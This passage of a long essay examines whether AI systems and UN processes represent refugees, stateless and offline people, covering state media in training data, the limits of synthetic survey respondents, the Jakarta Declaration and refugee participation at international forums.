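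*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measured how much state media is in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open collections of web text for training models. It counted as state media every outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The share was highest in some languages with little other text, including Uyghur (17.8% of pages), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). It was 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese.

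Outlets under government editorial control supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur text in the collection. The study also counts American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia as controlled, so this share is not all Beijing's. Still, a few governments produced much of the Uyghur text a model can learn from, and Uyghurs in China can hardly publish their own views in response.

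State media make up only about 0.2% of English-language pages, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in the 2013 data to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web text, while most controlled ones did not.

Hannah Waight and six colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2026 that state control of the news slants models' answers in the government's favour, even when the government does not regulate the model (Blueprint for Free Speech, *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*). Li, Haider and colleagues describe one of the *Nature* study's tests, in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

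Models can also pick up a slant from sources they look up before answering. Li, Haider and colleagues asked four models from 2024 who owned each of 251 disputed territories. When the models retrieved a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. Giving the models articles from all the rival claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia.

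It is less clear how much the language of a question matters. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. Changing the language altered a model's stance in 30 cases, and just over a third of those were complete reversals. This may be because a model relies more on text in the language of the question. Turkish text, for instance, may favour Turkey's position on the Aegean islands, and Greek text the Greek one. But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated its prompts into Russian, French and Chinese and found only marginal differences. All three languages have a great deal of text from many sources, so a stronger effect might appear in Turkmen or Uyghur.

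Refusals also vary by language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that two Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. The American models Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some refusals only meant that a model did not recognize the person, so a pattern that looks like censorship, as the Russian one does, may have other causes.

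A developer can at least ask a model the same question in several languages and treat any disagreement between the answers as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the answers may match only because the same opinions are missing from the training text in every language.

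## Can a language model stand in for people who were not asked?

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a member of some group would. A researcher who wants to know what women in rural Jordan think about AI and medicine might tell a model that it is a 45-year-old Jordanian woman with primary schooling and a low income, then give it a survey question and the possible answers. She can estimate the spread of opinion by running the prompt hundreds of times, asking the model to divide 1,000 imaginary women among the answers, or reading the probability it assigns to each answer. If real women like these have answered the same question in a survey, she can compare the survey's percentages with the model's.

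One survey company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Using a language model instead costs far less and puts no respondent at risk of arrest. *MatrAIx* (2026), a project with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, aims to simulate the world with 8.3 billion personas, about one for each person alive.

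The method has had some successes. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used models to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, which test how changing what people read changes their answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did, but were systematically too large, according to Synthetic Users, a company that sells simulated respondents. Another team built personas of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reports that the personas matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But this approach requires interviewing each person, and a team that can do that can also ask the survey questions directly.

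### Groups as outsiders see them

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) gave two reasons why a model may misrepresent people when it has only a description of them. Web text seldom records who wrote it, so a model prompted with a group's name tends to draw on what other people have written about that group. Training also rewards the most likely next word, which pushes a model towards the typical answer and makes the group's members seem too alike. The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups and found both problems. Dahiya notes that the first problem, the outsider's view, affects marginalized groups most. It would probably be severe for Rohingya women, since journalists and aid agencies have written much of what is online about them.

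### Which countries the models get wrong

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested nine open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 160 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries. They prompted each model to answer as 2,420 different groups, such as young women in Egypt, and compared its percentages with the real ones, with a score of 1 meaning an exact match. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. The simulations were most accurate for Australia, North America and Europe, and did badly for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Accuracy tended to rise with national income, internet use and the quality of government, so the models tended to do worst in countries where governments and online platforms already leave out the most people. The study could not test the models on countries that the survey skipped, such as Congo.

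The errors often made other countries look American. Over 95% of Iraqis surveyed said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, put both at around 40%. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

Prompting in the local language usually made the models more accurate, sometimes by a lot. When the survey made people choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. The model Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% when asked in English to answer as Jordanians, but gave security 79% when asked in Arabic. However, the Llama 3 models became less accurate in Arabic, and four of the eight models tested improved mainly for some language groups, which shifted the inequality in accuracy between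 countries without reducing it. The effect of further training on Arabic text ranged from a 1% loss in accuracy for Jordan to a 3% gain for Morocco.

Giving the models a group's real answers to three related questions worked more reliably. It nearly halved the unevenness of GLM-4-9B's accuracy across countries. The method requires a survey that has already reached the group.

A smaller study, Prama, Dodds and Danforth's *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, reached a similar conclusion. It compared eight kinds of AI persona with real people in Bangladesh on culturally specific questions. The real people did better than every model, with especially large gaps in empathy and credibility.

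### People with more than one trait

A single wave of a large American survey may include only about thirty Black Republicans, but a language model can simulate a thousand. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether such simulated people resemble real ones by comparing eight models with 15 waves of a Pew panel from 2017 to 2021. They collected about 21 million simulated sets of percentages.

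Researchers first measured each model's errors for Black Americans in general and for Republicans in general. A model that used both traits should make both kinds of error when it simulates Black Republicans, while a model that ignored one trait should only repeat its errors for the other. One trait alone explained the errors better than both together in 75 to 82% of cases, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 78%. Because one trait can fit better by chance even when a model uses both, the researchers calculated that this figure would have been 40% if GPT-4o-mini had combined the traits perfectly and 84% if it had always dropped one.

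Among real people, the effects of different traits on opinion roughly add up. Black Republicans, for example, differ from the national average by about the difference for Black Americans plus the difference for Republicans. The models most often dropped race and religion, the traits that best predicted real opinion, and they dropped minority identities more than majority ones. GPT-5.5's errors were about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but it was no better at combining traits. The study covers only the United States. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a model simulating a stateless Muslim woman who cannot read is likely to miss how some of those traits affect her opinions.

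Adding a description can even make answers worse. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The simulated groups were less accurate than if every group had simply received the survey's average answer. Accuracy was lowest for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Pew's own test found synthetic samples especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

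The errors run in different directions, so no standard correction will fix them. Wang and her co-authors found that simulated members of a group were too alike. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who asked for percentages instead of free text, found them more divided than real people. Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and gave some answers almost unanimously (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

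### Average answers and individual people

Suppose half the people in a village are devout, and only the other half would trust an AI system's medical advice. A synthetic version of the village could match both percentages and still include many devout people who would trust the advice, though the real village has none.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for errors of this kind in six models. They used 100 questions from each of two American surveys, with 2,594 and 5,453 respondents. They compared the distance between each real person's answers and those of the closest synthetic respondent with the distance to those of the closest other real person, focusing on the people the synthetic sample matched worst. A ratio of 1 between these distances means the synthetic sample covers real people as well as a second human sample would.

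| Source of the synthetic sample | World Values Survey, US | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Real percentages plus links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The sample in the second row has no coherent people in it, because each answer is independent of the others, but it still did better than the models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two statistical methods started from the real answers and the models did not. When the researchers adjusted the models' percentages to match the real ones, the models did better than the second row but not the third. People with unusual combinations of views are the most likely to disappear from such a sample.

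### The circularity problem

Researchers could measure all these errors only because real people had answered the same questions. A simulation of people whom nobody has surveyed cannot be checked this way, and once someone collects enough of their answers to check it, the simulation is hardly needed.

A language model's accuracy on frequently polled questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that a synthetic sample came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by up to 12.8 points. Their firm sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but Dahiya, who sells simulations, cites a similar finding. On new material, the answers of AI copies of individual people correlated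 only weakly, at about 0.20, with those people's own answers.

Getting the same answer from repeated simulations does not show that the answer is right. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that Jahn and colleagues generated 21 synthetic datasets about plant-based meat and found that they had come to match one another more closely than they matched people's answers. Under authoritarian rule, even a model that matches survey answers perfectly may mislead, because those answers leave out what frightened people hid.

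SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) describes a competition that scores models on surveys of about 40,000 people in 14 countries, including 10,300 respondents in a survey of Syrian refugees. The surveys are unreleased, so no model can have memorized the answers. A model that predicts no better than the overall percentages scores 0, and one that predicts perfectly scores 1. However, the models receive some of each person's answers, so the competition tests whether they can fill in the rest of a partly completed questionnaire.

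The organizers also suggest correcting a model with a small human sample. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of the 10,000 adults in a camp want medical advice from an AI system. Interviewers ask 200 of them, chosen at random, and 55% say yes. The model had predicted 68% for those 200, which is 13 points too high, so the corrected figure for the camp is 57%. This estimate can be more precise than one from the interviews alone if the model predicts individual answers well. But the method works only if every adult in the camp could have been chosen for an interview.

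### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two AI personas that researchers at the United Nations University built in 2025. "Ask Amina" represented a middle-aged refugee woman from Sudan in the Metche camp in Chad. "Ask Abdalla" represented a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group whose attacks many people in the camp had fled. Each was a talking video avatar that ran on an OpenAI model. For each persona, an AI program called an "anthropologist agent" found and organized several dozen reports and surveys and a similar amount of literature, religious text, local news and social media. When a user asked a question, the system looked up relevant passages and used them in its reply.

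Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys that were not in its collection. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees, and Amina got 16 right. It missed these four:

| Question | Real refugees | Amina |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% did | Had no diagnosis |
| Are you vaccinated against measles? | 96.4% were | Was not sure |
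| Have you received an education? | 77% of women had not | Had been to school |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% of households said no | They had |

The 80% score is less impressive than it sounds. Twelve of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and "yes" was correct for ten of them. Amina got eight of the twelve right, fewer than a program that always said yes. Several other questions overlapped. Two were about whether most of the refugees were women and children, and Amina answered both with a figure of nearly 90%, which sounds more like an aid agency's report than something a refugee would say. Hardly any of the questions were about opinions. The scoring also ignored disagreement among the refugees, since Amina could speak for the 58% who had borrowed money but not for the other 42%. Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that the persona may answer differently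 when asked again.

Abdalla was not tested numerically. In a practice negotiation over aid convoys to the city of El Fasher, it said it was committed to protecting civilians and eventually proposed joint inspections with neutral observers. In October 2025 the real RSF captured El Fasher after a long siege, amid reports of mass killings of civilians. Abdalla may have been much easier to bargain with than the men it imitated.

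Aid workers, mediators and development experts tried the personas at a workshop in May 2025, and many objected. One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones could tell their own stories. Others feared that the personas would reinforce bias or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering", as Albrecht (2025) reports in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*.

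Albrecht replied that personas should complement contact with refugees, not replace it, and that spending on rules for the technology should match spending on the technology itself. He told 404 Media, in *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, that the team was "just playing around with the concept" and was not proposing a solution for the UN. His colleague Eleonore Fournier-Tombs said that if the UN stayed out, a company would deploy such agents without any real principles. Their caution is welcome, but Albrecht's working paper suggests that personas could replace older methods where the risk is high, and that Amina's quick answers could help make a case to donors about whose needs come first.

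### Proxies for unheard people

Researchers at the university's institute in Macau have suggested using AI proxies to represent future generations or any other marginalized group in decision-making. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, supports the idea provided that communities know about their proxies and can opt out, and that people own their digital counterparts and can adjust them. In the working paper, he also recommends that refugee-led organizations from Darfur have the power to approve or change Amina.

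These conditions would give the people represented some of the control that informal representatives usually deny them, but they are hard to meet for the people who most need a proxy. A woman in Metche with no phone may never learn that a persona exists, in which case she cannot opt out. Refugee organizations that can review every answer a persona gives could also attend the meeting themselves.

The best argument for synthetic respondents is that officials would otherwise simulate refugees' views themselves. Where fighting or disease rules out a survey, an official will still decide who gets food, relying on old reports and her own idea of what refugees want, and she may have read less than the model was trained on. This argument holds for urgent decisions about material needs, where someone can soon check the result on the ground.

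Language models are much weaker at estimating opinions. One model estimated that 100% of people in Jordan would choose freedom over security. An official who knew nothing about the country might have guessed an even split and been far closer. A false number can be worse than none because it looks like knowledge and removes the pressure to ask people. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues, who are running the competition with UN agencies, warn in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* that a poor model "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number".

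Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates forecasting from measurement. An election forecaster may use any method, because the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. A synthetic survey of attitudes to AI is also a forecast, of what people would say if asked, but usually nobody asks them, so it goes unchecked. Refugees who never spoke have not authorized anything, even if a model guesses their words accurately, and they had no chance to change their minds, refuse the question or raise a different one.

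Synthetic respondents are still useful for work that real people will later correct. A survey team can use them to find confusing questions, draft answer options it had not thought of, or rehearse an interview. Aid workers at the Amina workshop saw some value in using personas to examine their own assumptions before meeting refugees. If a model is uncertain about a place, or several models disagree about it, that may be a reason to send interviewers there first, though confident agreement is no reason to skip a place. Using a model to fill in skipped answers is riskier. Researchers who do so should use a random human sample to correct the errors and publish how many answers came from a model.

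An interpreter of humanity's interests should not report a language model's output as what a group thinks, even with a warning, because people who quote the number tend to drop the warning. If a team has used refugees simulated by a model to draft its questionnaire, it should leave the simulated answers out of the results.

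## How can stateless people and refugees take part?

If AI personas cannot speak for refugees, refugees and stateless people need ways to speak for themselves. Their legal status largely determines which ways are open to them.

### Refugees, stateless people and bodies made up of states

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there and so cannot or will not rely on its protection. The persecution she fears must be based on her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A separate 1954 convention covers stateless people, whom no state considers its nationals. They may never have faced persecution or left the town where they were born.

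A Nicaraguan journalist who has fled to Costa Rica is a refugee but normally still has her nationality. If her government took it away, as it did to more than 300 of its critics in February 2023, she could become stateless as well. Most Rohingya in Bangladesh are both refugees and stateless.

The difference matters in the UN General Assembly and other bodies made up of states. Nicaragua has a seat there, and its diplomats are supposed to speak for the journalist, even though they answer to the government she fled. If that government fell, she could help choose the next one. A man born in Côte d'Ivoire whom no country recognizes as a national has no such prospect, and no diplomats are supposed to speak for him, because each state speaks for its own nationals.

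### Arendt's "right to have rights"

Hannah Arendt lost her German nationality in 1937 and was stateless until she became an American citizen in 1951. That year she published *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, which contains the classic account of statelessness. The declarations of rights of the eighteenth century stated that people have rights simply because they are human, whatever their government does. Between the world wars, millions of Europeans lost the protection of any government and had only their humanity to appeal to. Arendt observed that no authority would protect them on that basis, and concluded that the supposedly universal rights had depended on citizenship. She argued that people therefore needed a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to a political community that judges them by what they do and say.

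Hannah Arendt's test for whether someone had been put outside the law was whether committing a small crime would improve his legal position. The police could detain a stateless man without charge, but if he stole something he would get a lawyer and a trial like any other thief. She thought the deepest loss was of "a place in the world which makes opinions significant and actions effective". A stateless person might be free to say whatever he liked, because his opinions had no effect. Refugees surveyed in a camp can be in the same position if nobody has to act on their answers.

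The law has improved since Arendt wrote. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, obliges states to respect most of its rights for everyone in their territory, including stateless people. But it reserves the right to vote and take part in public affairs for citizens, so her argument still applies to political participation, even where it no longer applies to fair trials.

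The philosopher Jacques Rancière objected in 2004 that her account leaves nothing for people without rights to do, although people often win rights by acting as though they already had them. A few hundred Makonde did something like this in Kenya in October 2016. Their families had come from Mozambique decades earlier to work on plantations, and Kenya had never recognized them as citizens. They marched from the coast to Nairobi, where President Uhuru Kenyatta met them and ordered officials to register them by December. They had no seat in any decision-making body, so they needed a president who was willing to concede.

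### How AI already affects them

Many online forms ask for a nationality and offer no option for people who have none. Jason Tucker (2025), in *Statelessness Studies in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that designers assume everyone has a citizenship, or copy an existing list of countries. Companies then resell and reuse the software, which spreads the gap to systems for travel or employment. People can see that a menu option is missing, but nobody may notice if an AI system has learned the same assumption from its training data.

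Governments also use automated systems to process citizenship applications, passport renewals and asylum claims. In July 2025 the UK announced a trial of software that estimates migrants' ages from their faces. Tucker, in *We Need to Start Talking About Artificial Intelligence and Statelessness* (2025), warns that a stateless child wrongly classified as an adult by the software could lose safeguards, including a lower fee for a citizenship application. He adds that such tools tend to overestimate the age of people with darker skin. Harm has already occurred in the Netherlands, where the tax agency used an algorithm to look for fraud in child benefit claims and wrongly demanded repayment from tens of thousands of people. One of the algorithm's risk indicators was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen.

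Tucker's term "citizenship-bias" refers to the lack of good data on people whom states never recorded. He adapted it from Caroline Criado-Pérez's work on medicine, where researchers long treated male bodies as the standard and so learned too little about women. If a state has kept a stateless community out of its clinics and schools, its health and school records will include few people from that community. A system trained on those records to decide who qualifies for a service may fail to recognize these people as eligible, even after they gain citizenship. Tucker argues mainly by analogy and gives no measured case of this in a formerly stateless group, but the mechanism is plausible.

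An official record can exclude people as effectively as the lack of one, as happened in north-eastern Kenya. During droughts and food shortages, some Kenyan families of Somali ethnicity registered as refugees at the Dadaab camps to get food and schooling. When their children grew up and applied for national identity cards, their fingerprints matched entries in the refugee database, and officials turned them down. Haki na Sheria, a Kenyan legal aid group, estimated that this affected at least 40,000 people. Without a card they could not vote, open a bank account or travel safely through police checkpoints. The fingerprint matches were accurate, but the rule that a person with a refugee record could not be Kenyan was wrong, and better software would only have applied it to more people.

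Tucker also suggests that governments could use AI to find people at risk of statelessness, and that lawyers could use it to draft these people's cases. UNHCR's *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026) describes a pilot tool that analyses the laws of more than 200 countries on the rights of refugees and stateless people. Other tools forecast displacement or look for bottlenecks in asylum procedures. Refugees therefore have a direct interest in how UNHCR, their usual advocate, designs its own systems.

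### The Jakarta Declaration

A global group of displaced and stateless experts has drafted a right to take part in such decisions. They wrote the *Jakarta Declaration on the Right to Participate* (2025), formally an "independent declaration", over two years with academics, lawyers, aid workers and officials. They finished it on 15 December 2025, after more than 100 other experts had commented on it. It covers refugees, asylum seekers, people displaced within their own country, victims of trafficking, stateless people, and people who were displaced or stateless in the past.

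The right applies to decisions that directly or indirectly affect the protection and human rights of stateless people and refugees. It covers a general policy only if the policy affects them differently from others, so the right is much narrower than the all-affected principle. A government that used AI to assess asylum claims would clearly have to involve refugees. A company deciding how its chatbot discusses marriage probably would not have to, unless its choice affected them differently from others.

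The duties fall on states, international organizations, charities, donors and private firms that deal with displaced or stateless people. They would have to involve these people from the earliest planning, give them information in a form they can use, and pay for interpreters, legal help and other support. They would also have to protect participants from threats, explain in writing how their contributions affected the decision, and offer a remedy if they failed to do any of this. The commentary argues that other people cannot rightly contribute on refugees' behalf, however good their intentions. That would rule out both AI personas and aid agencies as substitutes.

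No state negotiated the Declaration, and it binds nobody. Its drafters hope that governments and organizations will endorse it and that it will influence later law. They have identified a gap in the existing treaties. Under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a stateless girl of seventeen has an express right to be heard in matters that affect her. She loses that right at eighteen, and no treaty gives stateless adults an equivalent. According to the Global Compact on Refugees (2026), supporters at an April 2026 event presented the Declaration as a step towards making participation a standard rather than a favour. They also reported that institutions were changing more slowly than their promises implied.

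The drafters are self-appointed, and most people in refugee camps will never have heard of them. This matters less because they are asking decision-makers to listen to a wider group, which nobody in that group has much reason to oppose. It would matter more if they were making concessions in other people's names.

### Refugees at the Global Refugee Forum

The best-documented attempt to include refugees in international decisions is the Global Refugee Forum, a meeting every four years where governments and others make pledges under the Global Compact on Refugees, a non-binding UN agreement from 2018. R-SEAT's *Participation for Purpose* (2026) reports that 260 of the 1,486 participants (17.5%) at a progress review in Geneva in December 2025 had experienced forced displacement, compared with 8% at the 2023 forum. Their number probably fell, though, because the 2023 forum had around 4,200 participants,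 and 8% of that is more than 300.

UNHCR's own account, the Global Compact on Refugees' *Towards Influence* (2026), adds that the agency paid for 127 displaced and stateless people and other local representatives to attend. Every one of the 27 side events and spotlight sessions had a speaker who had been displaced or stateless. Seven governments, all of rich countries, included refugee advisers in their delegations: Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the UK. R-SEAT's *Great leap forward or status quo?* reports that Brazil and Uganda had also brought refugees in 2023, and that Brazil gave them part of its speaking time.

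There is less evidence of influence. In July 2025 UNHCR consulted 67 people, most of them from organizations led by displaced or stateless people, about the programme for the review. All five of their top themes appeared in the programme, but they had chosen them from a list that UNHCR drew up. Refugee-led groups now help to lead 9 of the 47 large joint pledges, and 27 of the 47 have some arrangement for involving displaced people. New Zealand's refugee panel took part in reviewing how well the government had kept seven of its own pledges, which gave refugees a small role in holding it to account. None of this shows that a government changed a policy because of what refugees told it.

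R-SEAT, a refugee-led organization, concludes that refugees' influence has not grown as much as their attendance. Refugees mostly spoke in short slots that the organizers had designed, and much of the useful business happened in English between sessions. One member of an advisory body asked UNHCR staff to introduce her to government representatives, but they never did. R-SEAT interviewed only 18 people, mainly from East Africa and Latin America, so its findings are indicative. Its criticism is more credible because it helped to train participants and sits on UNHCR's refugee advisory board, which gave it reason to call the event a success. The 166 participants in UNHCR's own follow-up meetings made the same complaint. In a joint statement at the review, published as UNHCR's *Global Refugee Statement* (2025), refugees said that "consultation without decision-making power is not meaningful participation".

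We can learn little about stateless people in particular from these figures, because the reports usually count them together with refugees and the compact deals mainly with people who have fled. Someone who has lived in Thailand all her life without a nationality has less reason to be at a refugee forum, so stateless people also need organizations of their own. Stateless people in the United States founded one called United Stateless, which campaigned for the government to recognize statelessness. In August 2023 the immigration service issued its first guidance to officers on how to identify stateless applicants. As in the Makonde case, the campaign targeted a national authority that could change people's status.

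Consultation about humanitarian AI is at an earlier stage. UNHCR says it works with refugee-led organizations to identify problems and design solutions, and in May 2026 it helped five young refugee innovators attend an AI summit in Nairobi. Its announcement gives no example of a tool that refugees changed or stopped. In its AI policy, UNHCR promises to test new products with communities, but someone else has usually decided what to build before testing begins. The Jakarta Declaration would require the agency to consult refugees before that decision, when they could still ask for something else, such as more interpreters.

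### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A stateless scientist could be a member, but she would serve as an expert, not a representative. Refugees could more realistically hope that the panel will collect evidence about them.

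The Dialogue is more open. It "gives every country a seat at the table", UN secretary-general António Guterres said in remarks that IT-Online published, and its founding resolution also admits "all relevant stakeholders", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A stateless person has no country, but stakeholders could sign up in advance to speak, as governments could, so a refugee-led organization could have asked for the floor. UNHCR or a campaign group could have spoken on refugees' behalf, and a government could have put a refugee in its delegation, as seven did at the refugee forum.

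It is unclear whether any refugee or stateless person spoke at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organizations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists recurring themes, including human rights, children and the needs of developing countries, but doesn't mention refugees or statelessness. It is a short account of two days of speeches, so the omission is only weak evidence that none spoke. Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) is probably an example of surrogate representation, since Access Now is a digital rights group that campaigns for communities at risk.

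Tucker had urged UNHCR in September 2025 to raise statelessness in both new bodies. Three days before the Dialogue opened, the agency publicized its AI projects ahead of a technology summit in Geneva the same week. It didn't mention the Dialogue, but it may still have raised statelessness there. Five civil society coalitions later reported gaps in the representation of marginalized groups, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. Civil society groups have also asked for better access to speaking slots. In CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they name ethnic minorities, Indigenous peoples, women and girls, LGBTIQ+ people and youth as examples, but not stateless people.

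The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may be harder to reach. R-SEAT found that visa problems kept some refugee leaders away from Geneva, and a stateless person without a travel document may be unable to enter the United States. Governments will also hold separate consultations to agree on priorities for AI governance, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. Because those talks are between states, people without a state could be left out of the part of the process that produces an agreed text. South Korea, one of the two countries chairing the process, has some experience of including refugees. Its national refugee forum in 2025 had 40 refugees among 167 participants, and a group of refugees helped to plan it.

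### Are the delegates typical?

Refugees who speak at international meetings are seldom typical. They tend to speak English, run organizations and have travel documents. About half of the 70 refugee experts at the 2023 forum came back for the 2025 review, because UNHCR wanted people who already knew the process. Training beforehand was in English, French, Spanish and Arabic, which would not have helped someone who speaks only Rohingya. R-SEAT also found that LGBTQI+ refugees had little presence in the official events.

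It matters more that people in a camp can question and replace their delegate than that she is typical of them. Diplomats are not typical of their fellow citizens either, and a delegate who understands the procedure may achieve more for a camp than one chosen by lottery. The Jakarta commentary notes that critics often call refugee-led organizations unrepresentative, while donors rarely pay for the meetings and elections that would make them more representative. People without citizenship can still elect leaders. In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi authorities began trying elections in parts of the Rohingya camps, where the authorities had previously appointed the leaders. An elected camp leader who reported back after a meeting on AI would have a better claim to speak for refugees than most people who now do so.

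### Separate seats

Stateless people are too few to gain much from proportional representation. Based on the official count, they would fill one or two of the 3,000 places at the Global Dialogue. Refugees, who numbered 41.6 million at the end of 2025 according to fundsforNGOs (2026), would fill about fifteen. Without reserved places, both groups could easily be overlooked.

Reserved places can also isolate people. At the 2025 review, the Speakers' Corner was entirely for refugees and stateless people, which guaranteed them a chance to speak but did not guarantee that ministers would be listening. A refugee adviser in a government delegation is closer to the negotiations, but she attends only if the government invites her and may have to keep quiet about its treatment of refugees. Some stateless people may dislike a permanent seat for the stateless because they want a nationality and an ordinary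 vote.

The Arctic Council offers a possible compromise. Its eight member states make the decisions, but six Indigenous organizations take part in the meetings, may speak on any item and have a right to be fully consulted beforehand. Governments could give a few organizations led by refugees and stateless people the same standing in their talks on AI. They would then have to hear these organizations before settling the text, though this would not give anyone what Arendt called the right to have rights.

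### Whether host states must consent

Holding a meeting in a refugee camp usually requires the host government's permission. Governments also control travel documents and the registration of organizations, and some regard political activity by refugees as a threat. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects refugees' right to form only non-political associations, and Bangladesh has not joined it. An outside group that ignored the authorities could lose access to the camp or leave the refugees to face the consequences.

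This is a strong reason to negotiate with host governments about access, but it only weakly supports letting them choose the delegates or approve what the delegates say. The argument from self-determination is weak here because the host country's institutions do not treat stateless people as members. The government holding the veto would often be the one that refuses them a nationality. International law also protects freedom of expression for everyone in a country, citizen or not.

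The Jakarta commentary goes further and argues that authorities should not exclude willing participants merely because they cannot guarantee their safety. That seems right for a refugee leader who understands and accepts the danger, but it is less convincing if her participation could bring reprisals against neighbours who never agreed to the risk. If a host government refuses access to the camp, an AI developer or UN body can still invite refugees from the same community who live elsewhere, provided it does not present their answers as those of the people in the camp.

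## How can people who are offline or cannot read be consulted?

Unlike some refugees, most people who are offline or cannot read have no organization that can send a delegate to a meeting. Anyone who wants their views has to ask them aloud, at home, by phone, over the radio or in a meeting. Researchers have tried most of these methods on subjects such as floods, cholera and climate change. AI is a harder subject because many of the people concerned have never knowingly used it.

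### Interviews at home

Door-to-door interviewers can question people who have no phone and no schooling, such as the farmer in northern Ghana. This is usually the most expensive kind of survey, because the team has to hire and train interviewers who speak each local language and pay for travel to scattered villages. It can still miss absent workers and whole regions, as in Myanmar.

Picking one person at random from each household may still leave women underrepresented. Interviewers used this method in two Ugandan districts described in *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017), but the people who went on to take part were 59% male in one district and 66% in the other. The interviewers could choose only from the names given by the first person they met in each household, and some of those people probably left out women.

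Home interviews are also seldom private. A woman may not want to say in front of her husband and mother-in-law that she would like to ask a machine about contraception. In a study published in 2013, Simon Chauchard tested a cheap remedy in Indian villages. Respondents who listened to recorded questions through headphones and marked their own answers disclosed sensitive attitudes more often than those who answered an interviewer aloud.

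Politeness may be the most serious source of error when people are asked about a new technology. In 2012 Nicola Dell and colleagues reported on 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two versions of a product. Respondents were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the version they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely. If an AI company sends its own staff to a village, people there will probably overstate how much they like its product.

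### Random phone calls

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) ran one of the largest tests of telephone polling in poor countries. For UNDP's *Peoples’ Climate Vote 2024*, the polling company GeoPoll called mostly random mobile numbers in 77 countries, and interviewers asked 15 questions in 87 languages, including Rohingya. Almost everyone with a phone had a chance of being selected, whereas the 2021 edition had recruited people through adverts in mobile games, which required a broadband connection.

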